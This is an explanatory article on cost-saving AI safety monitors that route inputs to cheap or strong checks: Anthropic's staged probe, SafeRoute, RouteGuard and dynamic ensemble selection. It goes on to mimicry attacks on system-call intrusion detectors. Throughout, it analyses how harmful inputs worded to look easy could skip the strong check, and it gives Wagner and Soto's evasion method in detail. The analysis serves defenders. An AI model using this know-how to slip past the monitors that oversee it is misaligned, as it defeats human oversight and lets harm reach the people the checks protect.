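# Attacks that imitate easy inputs to weaken the checks a defense selects

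## Defenses that choose which checks to run

Companies that offer AI models to the public usually add checks that look for harmful requests and answers. A check is any detector, classifier, monitor or human review that can flag an input or an action as harmful. It may be a small classifier that scores each message, a second language model that reads the whole conversation, or a person who reviews whatever the software flagged. An engineer who approves an AI agent's commands before they run is also a check.

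Strong checks miss less than weak ones but cost more to run, so a defense that has both rarely runs all of them on every input. A component called the selector decides which checks each input receives, and the set of checks it assigns is the input's route. For example, a chat service might send every conversation about microbiology to a large reviewing model and the rest to a small filter, so the route of a question about tax returns would be the small filter alone. Selection saves a great deal of money and works well as long as the inputs that look easy are easy. However, an attacker with a harmful request can try either to beat the strong check or to word the request so that the selector doesn't send it there.

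### Why not run everything

A check can miss something harmful, as when a monitor lets a request for malware through because the user presented it as homework. It can also raise a false alarm by flagging something harmless, as when a filter blocks a nurse who asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous.

Even a low rate of false alarms is an obstacle when harmful inputs are rare. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. A check that catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest interrupts about 10,000 harmless exchanges a day, and fewer than one in a hundred of its flags is correct. Adding checks increases false alarms if the defense blocks an input whenever any check flags it. Five independent checks that each have a 1% false alarm rate together block 4.9% of harmless inputs.

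Anthropic guards its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on synthetic examples written to follow a set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first published version increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the added computation and the refusals made the system less practical to deploy.

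Larger checks are also slower. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) timed two existing guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label prompts and responses as safe or harmful. On one graphics processor, the model with 1 billion parameters processed 1,699 prompts in 11 seconds, while the model with 8 billion parameters took 51 seconds.

Users also notice strict checking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied a model release in July, states that the new safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cybersecurity activity as before. OpenAI acknowledges in the report that this creates friction for harmless users, and it lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

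### Three kinds of selector

One kind of selector keeps a reference set of past inputs, each with its correct label and a record of which checks judged it correctly. For each new input, the selector finds the nearest neighbours, the *k* stored inputs that resemble it most. For a request to repair a Python script, these might be ten earlier coding questions, and if the small filter judged all ten correctly, the selector runs only the small filter. Machine-learning researchers call this approach dynamic ensemble selection and have exact formulas for how reliable a check is in the neighbourhood of an input.

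A trained router also uses labelled past inputs, but only during training. At run time, it predicts from the new input alone which check will suffice. For example, a router might learn that role-play prompts tend to defeat the small guard and send them to the large one.

A staged system, or cascade, runs a low-compute first check on every input rather than predicting which check will work. If the score passes a threshold, the system escalates the input, meaning it sends it to a stronger check. A monitor for a coding agent could score every command this way and send only the highest-scoring few percent to a reviewing model.

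Each of these defenses uses a small computation to decide whether to run a larger check. That decision depends on features of the input, which whoever writes the input controls, and an input judged easy skips the larger check. A look-up selector judges an input easy if the weak check did well on similar inputs, a router if the input has the features of training examples labelled easy, and a staged system if the first score was low. In a staged system the selector and the weak check are the same component, so an input that fools it defeats both. A look-up selector is separate from the weak check, so a harmful input may resemble easy inputs and still be caught by the weak check.

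All three depend on past data, so they suffer from distribution shift, a difference between the inputs the selector was based on and the inputs it now receives. This happens, for example, when a company connects a monitor tuned on chat messages to agents that run shell commands.

The production monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI describe run their checks in stages, while the trained routers discussed here come from research benchmarks. Neither kind of system looks up similar past inputs when a new one arrives. Results about look-up selectors are therefore only indirect evidence about today's AI monitors.

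### Escalating on a first score

The new version of Anthropic's system is the best-documented staged monitor. It is designed to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Its first stage is a linear probe. As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The probe is a weighted sum of those numbers that Cunningham and colleagues trained to indicate harm. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. For a mid-sized open model, they estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small classifier.

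An exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 goes through the system as follows. The probe scores the text as the model produces it, averaging over recent tokens so that a single odd word does not set it off. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer goes out and no other classifier looks at it. If the score passes the threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the question and the answer together. The system then combines the two scores:

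$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each *z* is a logit, a score that is positive when the component rates harm as more likely than not. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives 3, the final score is 0.55 + 1.35 = 1.90.

The probe thus helps determine whether an input reaches the classifier, and its score also carries slightly more than half the weight in the final score. An input that lowers the probe's score by 2 may never reach the classifier, and even if it does, its final score drops by 1.1. However, the probe also contributes evidence of its own. Cunningham and colleagues found that its scores on jailbreak attempts correlated less with those of an external classifier than two external classifiers' scores correlated with each other, and that combining the probe with the larger classifier caught more attacks than either alone.

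The system ran in the background on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%, or roughly one refusal for every 110 escalations. Staging is attractive because a flag from the first stage triggers only a second check, so the designers can set the threshold low and accept a false-alarm rate that would be too high if every flag meant a refusal.

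Staging cut computation by a factor of about 40 compared with running a single large classifier on every exchange. It is less clear that staging reduced refusals. The headline comparison is with the first published system, which had a refusal rate of 0.38%, but a later build of that design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the single large classifier refused 0.038%, less than the staged system. The main benefit of staging was therefore the reduced computation, which came without a visible loss of robustness. In about 198,000 attempts by human testers, only one attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability, the lowest rate of the four systems compared.

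Unlike Anthropic's probe, which looks for harm, the first tier of OpenAI's staged monitors looks for a particular subject. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a version in which a fast classifier decides whether a user's message, the result of a tool call or the model's output concerns biology. If so, a reasoning model determines where the content falls in a taxonomy of biological threats and whether the user may see it.

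OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. The classifier's measured recall, the share of such content it caught, was 0.960, so about 4% would never have reached the reasoning model. Its precision, the share of its flags that were right, was 0.737. The reasoning model had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647 on a set of deliberately hard cases, which included jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version. Multiplying the two recalls would not give a valid figure for the whole system, because OpenAI measured them on different kinds of data. The company says it accepts false alarms in exchange for higher recall.

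By July 2026, the same two tiers covered cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry, and OpenAI had added classifiers that read activations for the two larger GPT-5.6 models. For higher-risk uses, these classifiers can pause an answer midway while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. In the two-tier scan, a flag from any first-tier classifier is enough to escalate. The GPT-5.6 card reports that, on a test set of borderline and high-risk cases, the whole system caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. The miss rate, the share of harmful inputs that get through, was therefore 5.2% for biology and 19.4% for cybersecurity. The cases were chosen to be difficult, so these rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic. They also cover the system end to end, so either tier may be responsible for any given miss.

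Staged checks have also spread from screening customers to monitoring a company's own AI agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (late October 2026) describes a layered internal monitor: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and finally a human response.

### Predicting which guard will be right

SafeRoute replaces the first score with a learned prediction. Lee and colleagues ran two of Meta's guard models, Llama-Guard-3-1B and Llama-Guard-3-8B, on a training set of labeled prompts and responses. They then gave each example a second label for the router to learn.

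| Small guard | Large guard | Label for the router | Guard that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | easy | small |
| right | wrong | easy | small |
| wrong | right | hard | large |
| wrong | wrong | easy | small |

The router is a small neural network that takes as input the small guard's internal representation of the last token, which the small guard computes anyway. If the router's output exceeds 0.5, the large guard's verdict is used. Otherwise, the small guard's verdict stands.

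In the last row of the table, "easy" means that the large guard would not help, which does not make the input safe to let through. Skipping the large guard is still economical, since there is no point in running it if it will be wrong too.

Lee and colleagues include an oracle, a hypothetical selector that knows the true labels and so always routes correctly. On the WildGuardMix test set, it needs the large guard for only 5.27% of examples. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.815, compared with 0.670 for the small guard alone and 0.709 for the large one. But its recall is only 0.741. The oracle errs only when both guards err, so both guards miss 73 of the 282 harmful examples in the set, and the labelling rule marks all 73 as easy. If the defender later added human review as a third check, a router trained under this rule would have learned not to send those inputs to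 the reviewers.

The real router is much less precise than the oracle. It sends about 19.7% of inputs to the large guard, averaged over six test sets. A larger guard also does not always catch more. On WildGuardMix, the 8-billion-parameter model had lower recall than the small one (0.621 against 0.663), though it raised fewer false alarms. The routed system had a recall of 0.645, slightly worse than the small guard alone. Routing did improve recall when the large model was IBM's Granite-Guardian-3-8B. On the prompt-only version of the test, recall was 0.690 for the small guard, 0.922 for the large one and 0.870 for the routed pair, which took about half as long as the large guard.

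Lee and colleagues also prove a bound on what imperfect routing can cost:

$$R_{\text{adaptive}} \le R_{\text{oracle}} + M\sqrt{P(I \ne t)}$$

Here *R* is the expected loss (the average penalty for wrong or unsure predictions), *I* is the router's choice, *t* is the ideal choice, and *M* measures how much the two guards' losses typically differ. Because of the square root, the bound tightens slowly as routing errors become rarer. If the router chooses wrongly on 1% of inputs, the bound still allows a gap of a tenth of *M* from the oracle. A more serious limit for security is that the probability *P* is an average over some population of inputs, while an attacker can search for the 1% that the router gets wrong. The bound also measures only the gap from the oracle, so it does not account for harmful inputs that both guards miss.

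A simpler policy would be to call the large guard whenever the small one is unsure. Lee and colleagues tried this, escalating when the entropy of the small guard's prediction exceeded 0.5 bits, which corresponds to an estimated probability of harm between about 11% and 89%. This policy identified hard examples less well than the trained router did (an average F1 of 0.35 against 0.50), because the small guard's uncertainty doesn't indicate whether the large one would do better. It also fails to send a harmful input to the large guard if the small one gives it only a 5% chance of being harmful.

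### A route with no expert on it

SafeRoute has a guard model judge every input, even on its easy route. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes RouteGuard, a system with a route on which none of its specialized checks run. Mo, Wen and colleagues designed it more to improve accuracy than to save computation. They argue that one model does badly when it has to judge hate speech, cyberattacks and an agent's unauthorized actions, so they trained five small expert models, each for one domain: agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks.

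A router reads the conversation and writes out the set of domains that seem relevant, for instance agent safety and cybersecurity. Each expert in the set names the violations it finds, and the system takes the union of their answers:

$$V(x) = \bigcup_{i \in R(x)} E_i(x)$$

*R(x)* is the set of experts that the router picks for conversation *x*, and *E<sub>i</sub>(x)* is what expert *i* reports. One expert is enough to flag a conversation. If the router picks no experts, the union of the reports is empty and the system outputs "safe". Mo and colleagues call this the null route and train the router to use it for every conversation without a violation.

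Conversations on the null route still get one capable check, because the router is itself a fine-tuned guard model with up to 8 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of an expert. But if the router mistakes a harmful conversation for a clean one, no expert checks the conversation and corrects the mistake.

Mo and colleagues also tested other routers with the same five experts, including a nearest-neighbour router, which selects by look-up. On test conversations from the same sources as the training data, the nearest-neighbour version reached an F1 score of 71.5 for detecting unsafe content, against 91.5 for the largest RouteGuard. Under distribution shift, on two sources held out of training, the scores fell to 29.5 and 66.3 respectively. Together with the accuracies reported for the same test (79.5% and 87.1%), those scores imply that the nearest-neighbour version missed at least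 about two thirds of the unsafe conversations. Because the experts were the same, the gap comes from the choice of route. However, this is one implementation on one benchmark, and a better measure of similarity might do much better.

The conversations in that experiment came from a new source, but nobody had written them to fool the router. An attacker can write harmful inputs to look to the selector as if they need little checking. Most inputs already get only the lighter check. About 94.5% of exchanges in Anthropic's system never reach the larger classifier, and about 80% of inputs in SafeRoute's tests stay with the small guard.

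## How a selector estimates which check is reliable nearby

A selector that looks up past inputs must estimate how reliable each check will be on the new input. Researchers in dynamic ensemble selection have studied how to make this estimate since the 1990s. They study classifiers in general, mostly on tables of measurements rather than on prompts or the actions of AI agents. A check that labels inputs harmful or harmless is a classifier, so their formulas apply to it directly, but their accuracy figures may not.

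Selection methods are based on the assumption that no check (classifier) in a collection is best for every input. A check's average accuracy doesn't show which inputs it handles well or badly, so the selector estimates each check's local competence, meaning its reliability on inputs like the new one.

### From neighbours to a verdict

Most methods follow the same procedure:

1. Build a pool of classifiers that make different mistakes, usually by training copies of a simple model on different random samples of the data.
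2. Find the *k* inputs in the reference set that most resemble the new input. These nearest neighbours form its region of competence.
3. Score each classifier on the neighbours, whose correct labels are known.
4. Select one or more classifiers by their scores.
5. Combine the answers of the selected classifiers, usually by majority vote.

The procedure is still in use. *Multi-stage Dynamic Selection for Cross-Project Defect Prediction* (2026) uses it to predict which parts of a software project contain bugs.

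The simplest score is overall local accuracy, the share of the neighbours that a classifier labels correctly:

$$\mathrm{OLA}_i(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x_j \in \theta(x)} \mathbf{1}\left[c_i(x_j) = y_j\right]$$

Here *θ(x)* is the region of competence of the new input *x*, *c<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>)* is the label that classifier *i* gives to neighbour *x<sub>j</sub>*, and *y<sub>j</sub>* is the correct label. The term in brackets is 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. The selection method of the same name uses only the answer of the classifier with the highest score.

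Two other well-known rules belong to a family called KNORA, for k-nearest oracles. *DESlib* (Cruz, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) describes an open-source Python library that implements many such methods. According to DESlib's *k-Nearest Oracle-Eliminate (KNORA-E)* documentation, KNORA-Eliminate selects only the classifiers that are right on every neighbour. If no classifier qualifies, it drops the farthest neighbour and tries again. If none qualifies even on the nearest neighbour alone, the whole pool votes. KNORA-Union includes any classifier that is right on at least one neighbour and gives it one vote for each neighbour it labelled correctly.

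### A message with seven neighbours

Suppose a chat service has a small filter, A, and two larger models, B and C. A new message arrives, and the selector finds its seven nearest neighbours. The table lists them from nearest to farthest, with each check's record.

| Neighbour | Correct label | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmless | right | wrong | right |
| 2 | harmless | right | right | right |
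| 3 | harmful | wrong | right | right |
| 4 | harmless | right | right | right |
| 5 | harmless | right | right | wrong |
| 6 | harmful | wrong | right | wrong |
| 7 | harmless | right | right | wrong |
| Local accuracy | | 5/7 = 0.71 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 4/7 = 0.57 |

Filter A passed all seven, which makes it right on the five harmless messages and wrong on the two harmful ones.

Suppose also that B would flag the new message, while A and C would pass it. Overall local accuracy selects B, so the service flags the message. KNORA-Eliminate first looks for a check that is right on all seven neighbours, then on the nearest six, then five, and finds none. C is the only check that is right on the nearest four, so it decides alone and the message passes. KNORA-Union also passes the message, by nine votes (five from A and four from C) to B's six.

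The rules give different results mainly because B's single mistake is on the nearest neighbour. Overall local accuracy counts it as one error in seven, but KNORA-Eliminate excludes B because of it, however far the region shrinks.

### Training a classifier to pick classifiers

Each of these rules relies on one criterion. In *META-DES*, Cruz, Sabourin and colleagues (2018) argue that any single criterion is error-prone, and train a second classifier to decide whether a member of the pool is competent on an input. They call it a meta-classifier because its inputs describe the behaviour of other classifiers.

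For each pair of an input and a classifier, META-DES computes five groups of features:

- whether the classifier was right on each of the seven neighbours;
- the probability it assigned on each of the seven;
- its overall local accuracy;
- whether it was right on each of the five stored inputs that drew the most similar pattern of answers from the whole pool;
- how far the new input lies from the classifier's own decision boundary, as a measure of its confidence.

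Twenty-one numbers describe each pair of an input and a classifier. The correct labels are known during training, so each row of 21 numbers can be marked with whether the classifier was right. A small neural network learns to predict this from the numbers. Even a modest dataset yields many training rows, since 200 inputs and a pool of 100 classifiers give 20,000 pairs. Cruz and colleagues used only inputs on which agreement within the pool fell below 70%, because selection matters most there. At run time, the network predicts separately whether each classifier is competent, and those predicted to be competent vote.

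Like META-DES, SafeRoute's router learns from cases where a guard was right or wrong. But it uses only the new input, while META-DES also looks up neighbours for each input.

META-DES has to run every classifier before it can choose among them, because two of its feature groups depend on how each classifier responds to the new input. This takes almost no computation with perceptrons, which are tiny linear classifiers, but if the checks were language models, selecting among them this way would not save computation. Overall local accuracy and the KNORA rules can work from stored records alone, so only the selected checks need to run. *Metacognitive Selective Ensemble for Mobile Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction for devices with little computing power, and proposes a way to manage which classifiers stay active without first collecting an answer from every candidate.

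META-DES's extra complexity doesn't always improve accuracy. On a liver-disorder dataset, it reached 70.1% accuracy, against 65.2% for the best of eight earlier selection methods. But on two artificial datasets, the overall local accuracy method beat it, 95.2% to 91.8% on one and 98.7% to 93.2% on the other.

### Measuring how hard an input is

Some inputs are easy for almost any classifier, and others defeat most of them. Researchers call the likelihood of misclassification the hardness of an input. A common way to measure it is the share of disagreeing neighbours:

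$$\mathrm{kDN}(x) = \frac{\left|\{x_j \in \theta(x) : y_j \neq y\}\right|}{k}$$

The numerator counts the neighbours whose label *y<sub>j</sub>* differs from the input's label *y*. A harmless question about tax returns whose seven neighbours are all harmless has a hardness of 0, while a harmful message with seven harmless neighbours has a hardness of 1.

The formula requires the input's correct label. If the message in the example above is harmful, five of its seven neighbours have a different label, so its hardness is 5/7, or 0.71. If it is harmless, only two do, and its hardness is 2/7, or 0.29.

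### Is selection better than a vote of the neighbours?

A selector that has found seven labelled neighbours could ignore the pool and give the new input the most common label among them, as the k-nearest-neighbours classifier does. *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN* (Cruz, Zakane and colleagues, 2018) compares this classifier with 18 selection techniques, 15 of which also use nearest neighbours to define the region of competence.

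They used 30 datasets, most of them small, including medical measurements, credit records and sonar echoes. For each dataset they trained 100 perceptrons on a quarter of the data, kept half as the reference set and tested on the remaining quarter, with 20 random splits. Every method that looks up neighbours used seven of them. The nearest-neighbour classifier also used the perceptrons' training data, so it had as many labelled examples as the other methods.

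The most accurate technique was *META-DES.Oracle* (2018), a version of META-DES tuned to bring the meta-classifier's choices as close as possible to those of an oracle. These are the mean accuracies of the methods discussed here:

| Method | How it uses the neighbours | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| META-DES.Oracle | as META-DES, tuned towards the oracle | 83.9% |
| META-DES | as features for a meta-classifier | 83.2% |
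| KNORA-Union | one vote per neighbour labelled correctly | 81.7% |
| KNORA-Eliminate | requires a perfect local record | 80.4% |
| Overall local accuracy | picks the best local record | 79.9% |
| Seven nearest neighbours | takes the majority label | 77.4% |

Selection therefore beat the plain vote by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points for these methods. One of the 18 techniques did slightly worse than the vote. Accuracy is also a crude measure for a defense, because it counts a missed attack and a false alarm equally. If one input in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

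The plain vote was the most accurate method on test inputs with a hardness below about 0.4. At a hardness of about 0.7, its accuracy fell to around 5%, while META-DES, META-DES.Oracle and KNORA-Union labelled more than half of the inputs correctly.

Much of this contrast follows from the definitions. When there are two classes, a vote of seven neighbours is wrong whenever four or more of them have the other label, that is, whenever the hardness is at least 4/7. The vote was therefore bound to do badly at a hardness of 0.7 and to do well when the hardness was under 0.4. But the experiment also shows that selected classifiers can be right even when most of the neighbours have the other label.

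A selector can get an input right even when most of its neighbours belong to the other class, because the neighbours determine only which classifier is used, and that classifier then classifies the new input. In the example, if the message is harmful, the neighbours' vote is wrong by five to two, but B has the best local record and flags the message. This works only if the pool contains a suitable classifier. For every hard input that a selection technique got right, Cruz and colleagues found at least one perceptron whose decision boundary ran through the region, so it could label neighbours of both classes correctly.

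### Skipping the ensemble on easy inputs

The neighbours' vote did best on easy inputs and dynamic selection did best on hard ones, so Cruz and colleagues proposed combining them. The system would first compute a new input's hardness, then use the vote if the hardness is low and selection if it is high. They expected this to improve accuracy and reduce computation, because only a few inputs would need the ensemble.

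DESlib includes such a switch, which its *DES base class* documentation lists as off by default. If a user turns it on, the default threshold is 0.3. Below that value, the library returns the neighbours' majority label without using the pool.

The switch cannot use the hardness formula because the correct label of a new input is unknown at run time. DESlib's *Instance Hardness* documentation therefore describes a separate function for the switch, which measures only how mixed the neighbours' labels are. With two classes and seven neighbours, the share of neighbours in the minority can be 0, 1/7, 2/7 or 3/7, and DESlib's *Dynamic selection vs K-NN* tutorial tries thresholds at about those four values. With a threshold of 0.3, the switch sends an input to the vote if at most two neighbours are in the minority, and to the ensemble if three are.

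Run-time hardness thus measures whether the neighbours agree with one another, rather than whether they agree with the truth, as the experiment's formula does. The neighbours in the example split five to two, so the run-time hardness is 0.29 whether or not the message is harmful. That is just under the threshold, and the vote passes the message. If the message is harmful, its true hardness is 0.71, in the range where the vote was right about 5% of the time and the best ensembles were right more than half the time. A harmful message among seven harmless ones has a run-time hardness of 0 and a true hardness of 1. This gap becomes more serious when someone can choose the wording of the message.

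The experiment therefore gives only weak support for the switch. It showed that the vote does well on inputs classed as easy using their correct labels, which by definition excludes any input whose neighbours mostly carry the wrong label. The inputs that look easy at run time include those cases. They may be rare in ordinary data, in which case the switch reduces accuracy only slightly.

The switch also removes the safeguard of keeping the selector separate from the weak check. DESlib uses an input's neighbours both to decide whether it takes the easy route and to classify it if it does, so the classifiers in the pool don't affect the result on that route.

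Souza, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2018), in *Online local pool generation for dynamic classifier selection*, instead treat a region as difficult if it contains a stored input that classifiers are likely to get wrong, and as easy otherwise. They compute the hardness of the stored inputs in advance from their known labels. The system classifies a new input in an easy region by a vote of its neighbours' labels, but for one in a difficult region it trains a new set of classifiers fitted to that region and selects among them. A message whose neighbours all lie deep among harmless inputs still counts as easy under this test.

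Souza and colleagues also examined how well true hardness tracks the errors of a selector that uses overall local accuracy. On 20 datasets, hardness matched the errors when the hardness measure and the selector used the same number of neighbours. When the numbers differed widely, within a range of 3 to 15, the selector made noticeably more errors on the inputs with the lowest measured hardness. An input that looks easy among its three nearest neighbours can look much harder among its fifteen nearest.

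### When the region misleads

Researchers have long known that selection methods are very sensitive to the region of competence. Part of the reason is that seven neighbours are a small sample. If its errors are independent, a classifier that is right on 70% of inputs in an area has about an 8% chance of labelling all seven neighbours correctly. In a pool of 100 such classifiers, about eight would have perfect records by luck, and KNORA-Eliminate would select all of them.

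A single wrong label can also change the outcome. Suppose a reviewer had mistakenly marked the first neighbour in the example harmless when it was harmful. With the correct label, B has a perfect record, so both overall local accuracy and KNORA-Eliminate select it. The neighbours split four to three, which raises the run-time hardness to 0.43, above DESlib's threshold. Correcting the label therefore sends the message to the ensemble instead of the neighbours' vote and changes the verdict from harmless to harmful.

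Selecting the right classifier is hard even with a better pool. Souza and colleagues describe earlier work with a pool built so that, for every training input, at least one classifier was right. Methods that select a single classifier still had difficulty identifying the right one, because they use only local data.

Researchers have tried to improve the region in several ways. In *Local overlap reduction procedure for dynamic ensemble selection*, Souza, Sabourin and colleagues (2022) change KNORA-Eliminate to discard the hardest neighbour first instead of the farthest. The original order assumes that the closest neighbours are the most informative, but the closest may be an ambiguous case on the border between two classes, and dropping the farthest first can remove every example of one class. In the example, if neighbour 1 has the highest hardness, the new method discards it, finds that B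 is right on the remaining six and selects B.

When one class is rare, as harmful inputs usually are, this remedy tends to discard that class's inputs near the border early, because most of their neighbours come from the common class and make them look hard. Souza and colleagues therefore also tested a corrected score, which divides each input's hardness by the share of the reference set in the other class. If a quarter of the reference set is harmful, they divide a harmful input's score by 0.75 and a harmless input's score by 0.25, so harmless inputs near the border tend to be discarded first. Across 64 datasets with unequal classes, the new method significantly outperformed KNORA-Eliminate and several other techniques.

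The correction can only protect harmful examples that are already in the region. If all seven neighbours are harmless, local accuracy measures only false alarms, so a filter that never flags anything gets a perfect score.

Other proposals change how the system stores or searches past inputs. *Enhancing dynamic ensemble selection* replaces the reference set with prototypes, a smaller set of representative points meant to preserve the distribution of the data without its noise, and reports higher accuracy than existing selection methods on 24 problems. Davtalab's *Dynamic Ensemble Selection using Fuzzy Min-Max Hyperboxes* estimates competence from box-shaped regions with gradual edges, which can take less computation than searching for neighbours. Other methods adapt the distance measure to reduce the overlap between classes in the region, and Souza and colleagues report that this has improved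 performance even where one class is very rare.

None of these changes removes the risk from distribution shift, which Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in the META-DES paper. A related experiment gives an idea of how much accuracy could fall. In *On Meta-Learning for Dynamic Ensemble Selection*, Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti (2018) trained the meta-classifier on one problem and used it to select classifiers on another. Accuracy was lower on all 11 datasets, by an average of about 7 percentage points, than with a meta-classifier trained on the same problem. On the sonar data it fell from 79.7% to 53.1%, roughly the score from always guessing the more common class.

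That shift was extreme, since the two problems were unrelated, but it was also accidental. The datasets in all these experiments consist of things like blood tests, sonar echoes and loan records, and nobody had altered them to deceive a selector.

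## Mimicry attacks on intrusion detection systems

Computer intruders disguise their attacks, and security researchers have studied these disguises for more than twenty years. The checks in this research are intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a computer or a network for signs of an attack. Some look for traces of known attacks. Anomaly detectors instead learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm at anything unfamiliar, so they can catch attacks that nobody has seen before. An attacker who knows what the detector treats as normal can try to evade it with a mimicry attack, which is altered to look normal while keeping its harmful effect.

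### Runs of six calls

A program has to go through the operating system to open a file, send data or start another program, and each request it makes is a system call. In 1996, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues built an anomaly detector that monitors the order of these calls. They took the idea from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones.

During training, the detector records a program's calls in normal use and stores every run of six consecutive calls. Calls 1 to 6 form the first run, calls 2 to 7 the second, and so on. Later, it counts a mismatch for every run that is not in the store. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, give the example of a hijacked mail program that writes to a file, starts accepting network connections and launches a new process in quick succession. A mail program would not normally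 do this, so several of the runs would count as mismatches.

The detector uses only the order of the calls, so it records the same call whether a program opens a shared library to read it or the password file to change it.

Anil Somayaji and Forrest later built pH (short for process homeostasis), a version that also slows down programs that behave abnormally. If there were *m* mismatches in the last 128 calls, pH delays the next call by 2<sup>*m*</sup> units of time. With a unit of a hundredth of a second, 10 mismatches cause a delay of about 10 seconds, and 30 cause a delay of about four months.

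### When mimicry is possible

Wagner and Soto worked out when an attacker can avoid such a detector completely. Let *A* be the set of call sequences that the detector accepts without an alarm, and *M* the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. Mimicry is possible exactly when the two sets have a member in common:

$$A \cap M \neq \varnothing$$

Any sequence in the overlap carries out the attack without raising an alarm. If there is no overlap, every version of the attack in *M* triggers the detector.

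Suppose there are only four calls, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the detector stores runs of two instead of six. In normal use, the program repeats *a b c*, so the store contains *ab*, *bc* and *ca*. An attacker takes control just after a *c*. The table shows two goals, one requiring an *a* and later a *c*, and one requiring an *a* and later a *d*.

| Goal | Calls made | Unfamiliar runs | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
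| *a*, later *c* | *a c* | *ac* | yes |
| *a*, later *c* | *a b c* | none | no |
| *a*, later *d* | *a d* | *ad* | yes |
| *a*, later *d* | *a b c d* | *cd* | yes |

In the second row, the *b* contributes nothing to the attack, but it breaks up the unfamiliar run. Padding can't help with the other goal because *d* never occurs in normal use.

An attacker can add unlimited padding, so nobody could try every variant against a real detector. Wagner and Soto solved this with finite automata, machines that read one symbol at a time and move between a fixed number of states. A detector that stores runs of six needs only the last five calls to judge the next one, so an automaton can reproduce it with one state for each combination of five calls and another for "alarm". In the toy example, the state is the last call. A second automaton recognises the sequences in *M* by tracking how many steps of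 the attack are complete.

Running the two automata side by side gives a combined automaton that accepts exactly the sequences in both *A* and *M*. Each of its states is a pair, such as "last call *a*, one step complete". The number of pairs is finite, so a computer can explore every reachable state and then stop. For the first goal, the search goes from (*c*, 0) through (*a*, 1) and (*b*, 1) to (*c*, 2), where the attack is complete without an alarm. For the second goal, the search can reach only four states without an alarm, (*c*, 0), (*a*, 1), (*b*, 1) and (*c*, 1). The attack is incomplete in all of them, so no disguise exists among the variants in *M*. The search took less than a second in Wagner and Soto's experiments.

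The proof depends on how completely the analyst describes *M*. If the analyst leaves out a way to do the same harm and the attacker knows it, an empty overlap gives no protection against it.

### Calls without effect

Padding makes *M* much larger. If the attack consists of the steps *m*<sub>1</sub> to *m<sub>n</sub>*, and *N* is the set of calls that the attacker can make without any effect, the variants are all the sequences of the form

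$$N^{*}\, m_1\, N^{*}\, m_2\, N^{*} \cdots N^{*}\, m_n\, N^{*}$$

The star means "any number of these, including none".

In the toy example, only one sequence of two calls achieves the first goal. If the attacker can make each of the four calls without effect, 792,697 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of ten calls achieve it. The detector accepts only one sequence of ten calls from the same starting point, *a b c a b c a b c a*, which is one of those 792,697. Even a detector that accepts very few sequences may therefore accept some version of an attack.

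Wagner and Soto found that an attacker can use almost any system call as padding. A call with invalid arguments fails and changes nothing, but the detectors they knew of did not check whether a call had succeeded. They identified only six Linux calls that an attacker could not reliably neutralise, and thought four of those would usually not interfere with the attack.

### An attack that had to change its goal

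Wagner and Soto tried their method on pH. They trained pH for two days on a file server while the server handled hundreds of large downloads. They then chose a published exploit, a program that uses a flaw in the server to give the attacker a command line with full privileges. pH detected the unmodified exploit.

Next, they built one automaton from pH's store of normal behaviour and another from the exploit with unlimited padding. The search found no overlap. No path through the server's normal behaviour could reach three of the calls the exploit relied on, so no amount of padding would have hidden them.

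The attack could work without any of the three calls. One created a directory, and the attacker could use an existing directory instead. The other two were needed only to open an interactive command line. Wagner and Soto therefore changed the attack's goal to adding a hidden administrator account to the password file, and searched again. After a few hours of trying variations, they had a sequence with no mismatches. It is more than 130 calls long, and only eight of those calls carry out the attack.

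Changing the goal replaced one *M* with another that overlapped with *A*. The detector had ruled out one kind of harm but not another. Here the substitute was about as bad, since a hidden administrator account also gives an attacker control of the machine. In another system, the remaining harm might be much smaller, and the detector would then be useful even though attackers can evade it. A defender therefore has to check whether *M* overlaps with *A* separately for each harm that matters.

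A stricter variant of pH accepted the sequence of calls when Wagner and Soto tested it, but they did not turn the sequence into a working exploit. They tested only one exploit, one server program and one detector, and said that this established a risk without showing how large it was.

### More information for the detector

One obvious response was to let the detector read more than the order of the calls. Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, describe a detector that learns what the arguments of each call normally look like, including their length, their characters and their structure. For an argument of length *l*, longer than average, it uses this bound on how likely such a length is:

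$$p(l) = \frac{\sigma^2}{(l-\mu)^2}$$

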